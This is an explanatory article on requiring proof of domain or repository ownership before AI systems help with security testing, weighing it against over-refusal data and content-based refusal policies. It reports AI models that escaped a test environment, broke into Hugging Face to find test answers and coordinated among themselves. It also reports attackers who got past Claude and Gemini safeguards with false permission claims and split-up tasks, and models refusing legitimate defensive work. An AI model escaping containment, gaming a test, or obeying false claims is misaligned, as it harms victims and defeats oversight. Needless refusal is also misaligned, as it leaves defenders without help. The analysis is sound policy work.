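# Proof of ownership as a condition for AI help with security testing

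## The proposal, and five things that "ownership" can mean

Proof of ownership, as a condition for AI help with security testing, is a proposed rule for AI systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A user who wants a website or a body of code examined must first show control over it, and the AI system then helps with that target only. The rule responds to a difficulty that every provider of a capable AI model faces: a defender and an attacker may ask for security work in the same words. Researchers call such requests dual-use. AI models often refuse them, and so turn away many people with good reason to ask.

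### Why the same request can be routine work or a crime

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do things its makers never meant to allow, such as reading another customer's orders. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that fixes it. The UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* describes the two main ways organisations look for their own vulnerabilities. A vulnerability assessment finds potential weaknesses. In a penetration test, testers who have permission attack the system to find weaknesses and learn how easily someone could exploit them.

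In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likens a penetration test to a visit to the doctor for a blood pressure check, but a test can be rougher than that suggests. According to one definition in the *penetration testing* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testers often launch real attacks on real systems and data, with the tools that actual attackers use.

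An engineer might ask an AI model to look for a flaw in a web shop's checkout page that exposes customers' addresses, and to confirm the flaw by retrieving one address. Honest testers ordinarily confirm flaws, because a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless and a developer wants to know before spending a week on the repair. The commands don't show whether the shop hired the engineer for this work. If it did, the test is routine, but if the engineer has no connection with the shop, retrieving the address is unauthorized access to a computer, which most countries treat as a crime.

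Requests about code raise the same problem. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities may be doing legitimate defensive testing or taking the first step of a breach.

### Refuse, help, or help on a condition

A provider could refuse everyone who asks for help with security testing. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such refusal. The researchers posed as a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test the login system on a staging site, a copy where developers try out changes. Claude Code declined, saying it had no way to verify Wikipedia's authorization. That was the right answer for the malicious user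 the researchers had in mind, but a real Wikipedia engineer would have received it too. Jones and colleagues expect that agents trained to refuse all testing of production and staging systems would quickly become useless to security professionals.

Refusal also stops fewer attackers than it might seem to. Providers that host a model can train it to decline requests and can filter its inputs and outputs. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that users of these models can leave out the filters and undo the training with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular models already circulate widely. A determined attacker whom the hosted models turn away can use one of these instead, but must supply the computing power and accept slightly weaker results. A defender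 who keeps to the rules of a hosted service may be left without help.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) supports helping everyone, within limits. The report, which covers how developers could share AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers, recommends open access and active promotion for lower-risk capabilities, and narrower access as capabilities grow. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, cautions that unrestricted access could let people without relevant expertise do more damage than they could alone.

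The remaining option is to help on a condition. Irregular lists five possible responses to a risky query, from plain permission to plain refusal, with "allow given some verification" in the middle. The verification might be a phone number or a full check of the customer's identity. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends this kind of managed access for medium-risk capabilities, but acknowledges that it takes more administration, may need new technical controls, and may keep useful tools from spreading.

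Conditions like these usually concern the user. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the harm in a grey-zone request depends on who makes it and for what purpose. His system would refuse such requests by default and open up categories of knowledge to users who prove their identity, affiliation or professional certification. Proof of ownership concerns the target instead. The provider need not know much about the user, as long as the user can show control of the target.

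### The proposal as a sequence of steps

Suppose a clinic has a website where patients book appointments, and someone asks an AI system to test it. The site's domain, the name people type to reach it, is clinic.example. The exchange would run as follows.

1. The user names the target, clinic.example.
2. The AI system issues a token, a string of characters unique to this request.
3. The user places the token where only someone with control of the target can put it, such as the domain's public records or a file on its web server.
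4. The system looks in that place for the token.
5. If the token is there, the system helps with security work on clinic.example, and on no other target.

Companies that sell automated security testing already work this way. AWS Security Agent, an AI product from Amazon's cloud business, runs penetration tests only against verified domains, and AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes the same steps. Verifying example.com also covers its subdomains, such as billing.example.com. Customers who have permission to test a site but cannot pass the check can write to AWS to request manual verification, explaining why they are entitled to test.

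The security firm Snyk sets a similar condition for its scanner. According to Snyk's *Verify domain ownership*, a customer can run a quick, superficial scan of a website before verifying ownership, but must verify it before running the extensive tests that can look like an attack.

The proposal would extend this condition from specialised products to general AI models, and from domains to repositories. A repository stores a project's code and the history of changes to it, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. A user who wanted help with the clinic's booking software would have to show that they control its repository.

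### Identity, control, ownership, authorization and purpose

Both companies describe their check as proof of ownership, and Snyk goes further by saying that passing it "proves that you own the domain and are authorized to run security tests." This treats placing a token, owning the domain and having permission to test as the same thing. A person can place a token without owning the domain, and can own the domain without having permission to test everything behind it. AWS comes close to conceding the first point when it explains that "only domain owners or authorized web administrators" can put a file on a web server, since an administrator may not own the domain.

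The clinic example illustrates the differences. A contractor built the clinic's website and maintains it on a platform that rents space to thousands of other sites. The clinic hires an outside firm to test the site, and the firm wants to use an AI system to do it.

Identity is who the user is, as a person or an organisation. All four parties could document theirs with a passport or a company registration. Wybitul puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under two dollars per user. With a confirmed identity, the AI system knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but it still doesn't know whether this firm may test this clinic.

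Control is the practical ability to change something. The contractor has control because they have the passwords to the domain's records and the site's files. A token tests for control. A draft from the IETF, the standards body for internet protocols, accurately calls the technique "Domain Control Validation", though people who use such checks commonly speak of ownership.

Ownership is a recognised right over a thing, and a single website can have several owners. The platform owns the servers. Who owns the booking software depends on the contract under which the contractor wrote it. For patients' records, the useful concept is NIST's *information owner*, an official with statutory or operational authority over specified information. That person works at the clinic and may never have logged in to the website's settings.

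The domain ought to belong to the clinic too, but it may be registered to someone else. Organisations sometimes let a web developer or hosting company be the registered holder of their domain. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, advises against this in *Good practices for the registration and administration of domain name portfolios*. Since 21 August 2025, the organisation named in the registration has counted as the domain's legal owner, according to *About ICANN's Registration Data Policy Update August 2025*, by the website platform Wix. If the contractor entered its own company name in the registration, it owns clinic.example on paper.

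Rights in a domain can also end. ICANN's *About Lost Domain Names* lists expired registrations and transfers without the registrant's permission among the common ways people lose a domain. Someone who took clinic.example through an unauthorized transfer would control it and could place a token as easily as the contractor.

Authorization is permission to test, given within stated limits by someone entitled to give it. NIST's *authorization* entry collects more than a dozen definitions, and several involve a right or permission that somebody grants. The AI system would therefore need to know whether whoever gave permission had the power to do so. The clinic can agree to a test of its own site, but it cannot agree on the platform's behalf to an attack on servers that also hold other customers' sites. The UK guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, which covers government services,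 requires explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software a test will review.

Purpose is what the user means to do with the result. The testing firm intends to write a report so that the clinic can make repairs, but a dishonest employee of the same firm might intend to sell the findings. Placing a token can't prove which of these the user intends.

| Party | What it holds | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
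|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Authority over patients' records; usually the domain registration; the right to permit tests of its own site | Its identity, and its registration if the entry is correct | Control, while only the contractor has the passwords |
| Contractor | Control of the domain's records and the site's files; permission to maintain them | Control, within minutes | That the clinic has agreed to a test |
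| Platform | Ownership and control of the servers | Control of any site it hosts | A right to examine the clinic's records |
| Testing firm | The clinic's permission to test | Its identity | Control, without someone else's help |

This is awkward for the simplest form of the proposal, because the testing firm fails the check despite having permission, while the contractor passes without having been asked to test anything.

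If everyone cooperates, the clinic can tell the contractor to place the firm's token, and the check succeeds. The token is then evidence that somebody able to change the site was willing to help the firm. That is evidence of consent, though strictly the contractor's. When no such help is available, AWS's manual route falls back on a written explanation of why the customer is entitled to test, and a person has to decide whether to believe it.

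### Explaining, producing and acting

"Help" can also mean several things. An AI system might explain how attackers abuse booking forms in general. It might produce something the user can use, such as an exploit for a flaw in the clinic's booking software or a patch that fixes it. Or it might connect to clinic.example and try the attack itself.

Linder and colleagues describe how a user's requests can escalate. They class scanning a private codebase for vulnerabilities as a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user also asks for an exploit for what the scan finds, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model is carrying out nearly all of the attack. Linder and colleagues suggest that a refusal policy could treat assistance and execution separately, because an organisation might reasonably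 let a model write code for a user but forbid it to run anything on the user's behalf.

A check on the target suits some of these kinds of help better than others. A general explanation has no target, so there is nowhere to put a token. An exploit has a target when the user requests it, but if the clinic's booking software is a common product, the user may be able to use the same exploit on every other site that runs it. The AI system can compare each action with the domain the user verified only when it connects to the site itself. The existing products from AWS and Snyk work this way, with the company's own system doing the testing.

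### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the condition is worth imposing depends first on how much refusals harm people like the clinic's testing firm, and on whether a model could avoid those refusals more easily by judging the content of the request or taking the firm's word. If a check is necessary, its reliability matters. Organisations that issue website security certificates have long relied on checks of domain control, so there is a record of how these checks fail and what fixed them. Repositories need separate evidence, because anyone can copy public code into their own repository.

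A successful check leaves other questions open. One is whose permission counts when a clinic, a contractor and a platform each have a claim to part of the same website. Another is whether a provider might do better to vet the testing firm once than to verify every site the firm works on. A third is whether anything reliably keeps an AI agent to the target that the user verified, since an agent that begins at clinic.example may come across links, shared servers and passwords that lead elsewhere.

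## What refusals cost defenders

When an AI model refuses a defender's request, the defender has to reword it, find another model or do the work by hand, all of which are slow during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses its title as a term for the friction that arises when protections meant for the general public hinder legitimate security work.

It is harder to say how often defenders face this penalty. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count, based on 2,390 conversations from a student competition.

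### A competition and three models from 2024

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote their requests for AI help during the attacks. Because every request was part of a sanctioned exercise, Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as an over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate request. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

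The researchers looked for refusals by searching the models' responses for set phrases such as "I can't help" and "violates ethical guidelines". Their total combines outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to be useful. By this count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis (studying what hostile software does), 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, and 18.9% for incident response (investigating and ending a break-in). The models refused no requests for log analysis, which means reading a system's records of what happened on it.

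The researchers also listed eleven words that attackers and defenders both use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a listed word and 11.2% of those that did not.

Models refused 21.8% of students' requests that claimed authorization without proof, compared with 11.6% of requests that made no such claim. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite the first group of requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat these claims as a trick, because attackers make them too.

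The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the listed words and the claims of permission together scored only 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. This suggests that defenders can't reliably escape refusal by avoiding a few words, because the models react to any request that resembles an attack in substance.

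### How far to trust the percentages

All three models are two years old, and providers have since changed their models and the filters around them, so 12.2% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for 2026 models.

The search for set phrases also marked a response as a refusal if it contained "potentially dangerous", "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". But a helpful answer about hardening a server might warn that an open connection is potentially dangerous, and an answer about malware can hardly avoid the word "malicious". The method may therefore have inflated the two highest refusal rates in the study.

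Three of the researchers checked the search by reading 200 responses. The search had marked half of them as refusals, but the readers judged only 35% to be refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this may not hold for the overall rate of 12.2%. The published agreement between the search and the readers implies that the search wrongly marked 35 responses and missed five refusals. Unmarked responses make up a much larger share of the full set than of the sample, so missed refusals could offset most of the wrongly marked responses. The overall rate may therefore be more accurate than the rates for single tasks.

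The researchers also sorted the tasks by keyword, putting each request in the first category it matched. Log analysis was last on the list, so a question about traces of malware in a log counted as malware analysis. The zero for log analysis therefore covers only log questions that matched no earlier category.

Most of the comparisons are correlations. Students who write "payload" may be making riskier requests than students who don't, and the model may be reacting to that risk rather than to the word. The rewriting exercise comes closest to an experiment, but it counted phrases as loose as "our network" and "competition" as signs of permission. In the one example that Campbell and colleagues print, a student wanted a tool for a competition try-out that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused, then answered in full when the request mentioned a "challenge"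 instead. The student had never claimed permission, and the tool is not obviously defensive. Models can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next, and the researchers don't report running the original wording a second time.

They also found a 50.0% refusal rate for requests that combined a listed word with a claim of permission. The other percentages suggest that this figure is based on about ten conversations.

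The study supports the narrower conclusion that 2024 models refused some legitimate defensive work, more often when it resembled an attack, and that users had little reason to think saying they had permission would help.

### Refusals by current models

The evidence on 2026 models consists mainly of single cases. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new configuration options in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and receiving the message in the title. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help read the code of a worm, a kind of malware that spreads by itself, even though the worm's targets included Claude Code.

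TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an exercise at ExtraHop, a threat detection vendor. Its staff asked AI agents to look for signs that someone had exploited a known flaw in Windows. Many models refused when staff named the flaw. Most completed the same investigation when staff described it as odd server behaviour, but one major model refused every version.

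These accounts show that over-refusal continues, but not how common it is, since people rarely write articles about requests that a model answered. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. Publishing those records would show how common over-refusal is.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and stolen credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

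Hugging Face's security team needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed (Fortune, 2026). The team set AI agents to read the log using commercially hosted models, which meant sending those models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' refusal training and filters stopped the work. TechTarget, quoting Hugging Face's engineers, reported that the models that largely refused were Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

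The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, without sending the attack data, which included stolen credentials, outside the company.

The investigation went ahead despite the refusals. Hugging Face writes that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion on the break-in, reports that the team rebuilt its timelines in about one day instead of three or four. Bianco writes that changing models delayed the response but doesn't say by how much. Without a substitute model, Hugging Face would presumably have lost two or three days while it was still working out which of its credentials the intruder had touched.

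Few companies could have found a substitute as quickly as Hugging Face, which works with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to run a large one. In its disclosure, the company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was harsher in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), arguing that responders need tools that don't refuse to examine hostile code. Delangue's company depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them.

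### Whether vetted access would have helped

Some providers loosen their safeguards for customers who pass identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for security professionals by the time SecureWorld published *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). In that article, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, therefore overstates the case when she argues that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

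Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme when the attack happened. OpenAI added it afterwards and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had been open since April, and the message Helton received when the question was blocked linked to the application form. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention an application to either company.

Approval from Anthropic would have solved only part of the problem. In mid-July, the programme covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. According to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, Anthropic also gave customers access to Fable 5 only if it could log their interactions and have staff review them. Records of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' details, and many organisations would refuse to hand them over on those terms.

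Hugging Face could have applied in advance for looser safeguards on Opus and OpenAI's models, and might then have completed much of the analysis with those models. Applying during the attack would have been harder. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, advises security chiefs on the SANS Institute's site to have a tested model as their fallback rather than rely on an exception process.

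Anthropic has since dealt with both obstacles. Its programme now has a level called Defense Access, which covers incident response and malware analysis and includes the company's Mythos models. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an option for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise to retain no data. Anthropic's remedy for cases like Hugging Face's was thus to vet the customer. Checking the customer's systems would have helped much less, because of the kind of work these customers wanted done.

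### Which refused tasks have a target

A target check, such as the token on clinic.example, can help only when the request has a target. The table sorts the tasks for which Campbell and colleagues give refusal rates.

| Task | Refused in the 2024 models | Target to verify | What a target check could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% | The user's own server | Little, since the advice is mostly safe to give anyone |
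| Malware analysis | 34.3% | None | Nothing |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | The scanned system, but none for a question about a published flaw | Evidence that the user controls the system |
| Incident response | 18.9% | The damaged systems, but not the attacker's tools | Support for repairs, but not for analysing the attack |
| Log analysis | 0% | Usually none, since the user sends text | Nothing |

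Malware analysis is the clearest example of security work with no target whose ownership could be proved. Someone who wants to understand a worm did not write it and does not control the servers it reports to. They could prove that they own the infected laptop, but the model would still be explaining the same code, and the explanation would be just as useful to someone who wanted to copy the worm.

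Logs raise a similar problem. Hugging Face's team could have shown its link to the company within minutes by placing a token on the company's website, but a model given a batch of attack commands could not have confirmed that they came from the company's servers. An attacker could pass the check for their own website, then paste in someone else's exploit and call it a log.

During a break-in, control of a system is also poor evidence of good intentions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intruding agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials for its code repositories and cloud accounts. With that much access, they might have been able to place an ownership token too.

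Instructions for switching off an unused service are useful to someone who runs a server and nearly useless to someone who wants to break into it. If models refuse such hardening requests, the provider should correct the safeguards. Although there is an obvious target to check, making administrators prove they control it would add an unnecessary step. Many servers also sit on private networks, where a provider can't look for a token unless the user opens a way in.

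That leaves tasks that would be dangerous if the model targeted the wrong system: scanning a network, testing a login page, or confirming that an exploit works. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with a Wikipedia staging site, for example, Claude Code declined because it could not verify permission. Current rules leave room for a check on the target of these tasks. Anthropic lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and triage security alerts, but warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. A target check could help with exploit validation when users want to test their own systems, but not with malware analysis.

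Campbell and colleagues do not report how many requests fell into each category, so nobody can calculate what share of the 291 refusals each of these distinctions covers. Still, of the two most refused tasks, one needs no ownership check and the other would not be helped by one. None of the refusals that Hugging Face, Helton and AppSec Santa met in 2026 depended on who controlled a target. ExtraHop's exercise did involve a particular network, but the name of the flaw triggered the refusals. An ownership check would probably remove less than half of the burden on defenders, mainly for people who test live systems.

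A proof-of-ownership check would help defenders only if it changed what the safeguards do. The 2024 models tended to refuse more when a user mentioned permission, so adding "this user has verified the domain" to a request might not reduce refusals, and could increase them. The provider would need to train the model to rely on the check's result, or relax a filter for the verified target.

### What refusals may achieve

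The Hugging Face break-in also supports the case for refusals. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, and the models found previously unknown flaws in software at two companies and spent days exploiting them. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently and without payment, say OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack among themselves. Joshua Wright, a penetration tester on the SANS panel, found no new techniques in the attack and judged it well below the standard of the best human attackers. But ordinary techniques often succeed, and few criminals could previously have applied them thousands of times over a weekend without staff.

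Providers also face political pressure. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. A company whose product has just been blocked for weak safeguards has a strong reason to err towards refusal. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, took the Hugging Face case as proof that American companies should not restrict work that Chinese models perform without refusing.

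Sacks's remark touches on the objection that attackers can switch to an open-weight model, which Provos (2026) argues at greatest length in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. He is criticizing a proposal to license advanced models, but his reasoning applies equally to refusals. He argues that restrictions work only while access to the model is scarce and controllable, and that hacking ability has already spread too far for that. Provos reports that he used less capable models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, to reproduce the kind of discoveries Anthropic had advertised for its Mythos Preview model. He also reports using GLM 5.2 to build a working escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it. The escape went through a component made for teaching, so it is weaker evidence about hardened commercial systems.

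Other evidence suggests attackers do switch. Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups moved to running models on their own machines after providers banned them. The security firm ThreatDown, which SecureWorld cites with a warning about its commercial interest, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as free of guardrails. Users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The count doesn't show how many of those users were attackers or how capable the models were.

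The reply to Provos is that an available substitute may still be worse. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By that estimate, refusing an attacker today delays their access to the withheld abilities by about half a year. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window", a limited time to get advanced AI to defenders before strong offensive abilities become widely available. In its August account of the break-in, OpenAI wrote that open-source models would soon be able to do what its own had done.

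A six-month delay helps defenders if they use it to fix flaws. Provos cites Verizon figures on the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. In 2025 companies fully fixed only 26% of them, and the median fix took 43 days. Six months is ample time for such a fix, but the delay helps companies much less if they leave a listed flaw open.

A responder whom a provider turns away and who falls back on an open-weight model faces the same lag of about half a year as a rejected attacker. Bianco thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, refusals do little to hold back attackers, and a well-prepared defender loses little beyond the trouble of switching. The wider the gap, the more refusals hinder both groups, so refusing both becomes less satisfactory and a provider gains more from a condition that tells them apart.

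There are no figures like Campbell and colleagues' percentages for the benefits of refusals. An attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no victim to count, and the provider may never again notice one who switches to another model. A provider can count the requests it blocks, but that total includes both attackers and defenders like Hugging Face's responders.

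## Judging a request by its content or by what the user says

To tell defenders from attackers, a provider can start with the user's account of themselves and the work they want done. The request already contains both, so the provider doesn't have to ask for a token or a passport. If either were reliable enough, users wouldn't need to prove ownership.

### Attackers who claim permission

Stated permission, a user's unsupported claim to be authorized, is the easiest evidence to fake. In the best-known case, operators persuaded Claude to help with an espionage campaign by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used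 Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

Anthropic calls this role-play the key to the operation, but the operators also used a second deception. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so Claude never received the whole plan. It is therefore unclear how much of the operation the group could have carried out with the false claim alone.

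An attack on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 raises the same doubt. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay outsiders for finding flaws in their systems. The attacker asked Claude for a penetration test of the federal tax authority and told it to delete the logs. Claude objected that honest bug hunters need to document their actions, not hide them. The attacker then changed approach and got past the safeguards. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

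Most of these details come from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that found the attacker's conversations with Claude and published its research as it announced $61 million in funding. Gambit says the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attack affected nine agencies over two and a half months. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having one. But Anthropic confirmed that someone had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and it banned the accounts. Gambit says the attacker also got advice from ChatGPT, but OpenAI says its tools refused.

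In November 2025, Google reported a clearer example of a claim changing a model's answer. Attackers were posing as security researchers, or as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants look for weaknesses in systems built for the purpose. One attacker asked Google's Gemini model to find vulnerabilities in an already compromised system, and Gemini declined. When the attacker asked again, claiming to be a contestant, Gemini helped. Google saw the same attacker use the competition story for several more weeks. Such stories were still common the following spring. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that made up a security audit to get help finding flaws in router software.

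The students whose requests Campbell and colleagues studied really were in a security competition, and some of them told the models so. A model that has only that statement to go on can't distinguish them from the attacker Google described.

Even a true statement about a user's security work may be misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the criminal could have shown an AI provider real payments from the victims. Other attackers in the report used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so their activity appeared to come from the customer. One political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

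Providers also can't recognise professionals by how skilled their requests are. Anthropic finds that an operation's technical sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because AI now supplies much of that sophistication.

Both spies and ordinary criminals made false claims in these cases. The cases can't show how often such claims succeed, because they include only attackers whom a provider noticed or who left their records exposed.

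### Rating the work instead of the user

Linder and colleagues propose that refusal policies should rate the technical substance of a request and ignore what users say about their intentions. Malicious users can disguise their purpose, and a request by itself rarely reveals it. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002 as one example of how a request may sound defensive or administrative and still serve an attack.

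Security experts developed the rating system by writing sample requests that ranged from harmless to plainly malicious and rating them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the ratings to distinguish them. They stopped when they could find no more obvious counter-examples, and ended up with five dimensions.

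The table applies all five to one sample request. The user supplies credentials for an organisation's cloud storage and asks the model to find files that appear to contain passwords, download them, and delete the last day's activity logs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | The model would perform the core steps of a theft |
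| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is malicious | Moderate | Stolen passwords can lead to further break-ins and large losses |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Low to moderate | The steps are standard cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited | An audit or investigation might occasionally need something similar |
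| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low | Defenders rarely search all their storage for passwords and then clear the logs |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model improves an attacker's chances. If the model does most of the work but a novice could have done it with a search engine, the improvement is small. Risk covers the damage if the attack succeeds. The last two dimensions estimate what defenders would lose if the model refused. Complexity matters to defenders too, since the answer to a difficult question is worth most to an organisation without its own experts.

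Linder and colleagues leave it to each provider to turn the ratings into a policy, but they give three examples. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It blocks the cloud storage request, as well as a request to review a domain's configuration file and suggest safer settings. The experts rated the risk of the configuration request as medium, even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy would block a lot of legitimate work.

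The ratings can differ for requests that look nearly identical. Two of the sample requests are about making software start automatically, one on Windows computers and the other on one make of network device. Three established classifications of attack techniques treat these as the same, but Linder and colleagues rate the second as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users. Windows administrators often need programs to start automatically, and antivirus software would probably detect abuse, whereas detection is weaker on network devices.

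Models don't draw these distinctions consistently. When the researchers gave the cloud storage request to three frontier models, all of them complied, but all refused the same request when it followed an openly malicious preamble. Three frontier models also refused to help copy users' posts from websites that try to block automated copying, which is arguably less harmful than taking an organisation's passwords and deleting the evidence.

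The preamble was an admission of bad intent, not a claim of permission, so this result doesn't show that the models would have complied with a false claim of permission. The refusals were reasonable, but the models' compliance without the preamble is a problem because few attackers will admit bad intent. Such an admission also deserves more weight than an assurance of permission, because an honest user has no reason to make a false admission. A provider could refuse users who say they mean harm and still disregard claims of permission, which would be a milder rule than ignoring stated intent altogether.

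### What content ratings miss

Linder and colleagues describe the framework as a synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement. Their experts mostly agreed about how much a request contributed to an attack. They disagreed about whether extracting data from one sensitive Windows file takes an apprentice, with one to three years' experience, or someone more experienced. Ratings of how often defenders make a request depended heavily on where the expert had worked, and Linder and colleagues would prefer to base these ratings on usage data. A provider would also need software to assign the ratings automatically, which Linder and colleagues leave to others.

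Attackers who split up their work are a more serious problem. The framework rates each request without the rest of the conversation or the user's history, so if an attack consists of fifty small requests, each may rate as a minimal contribution. GTG-1002 worked this way, and at its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Linder and colleagues accept that a provider must also look for patterns across requests.

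Splitting an attack into small steps would be less effective against a target check. In an attack on clinic.example, every step that connects to the site still has it as the target, so the attacker would need a token there. The check would not cover steps that don't connect to any system, such as writing an exploit for a common booking program.

The ratings are also designed to be the same for every user, so a policy based on content can't help the clinic's testing firm without also helping a stranger who sends the same request. Content can sometimes contradict a claim of permission, as when the Mexican attacker's instructions to delete logs did not fit the story about a bug bounty, but a more careful attacker would leave such instructions out.

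### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its rules for Claude Fable 5. When it made the model available again in 2026, it published a list of what the model's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous use, are supposed to block. The list divides security work into four categories.

- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, evading security software and tampering with logs. Anthropic intends to block all of it, while conceding that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. The cloud storage request would presumably belong here because of the logs.
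- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration tests, bug bounties and exploit development. Security professionals do this work every day, and it deliberately imitates an attack.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes secure coding, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic regards any refusal here as a probable mistake.

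Anthropic writes that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. It expects to block all such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. This rule would block the clinic's testing firm, however carefully the firm worded its request.

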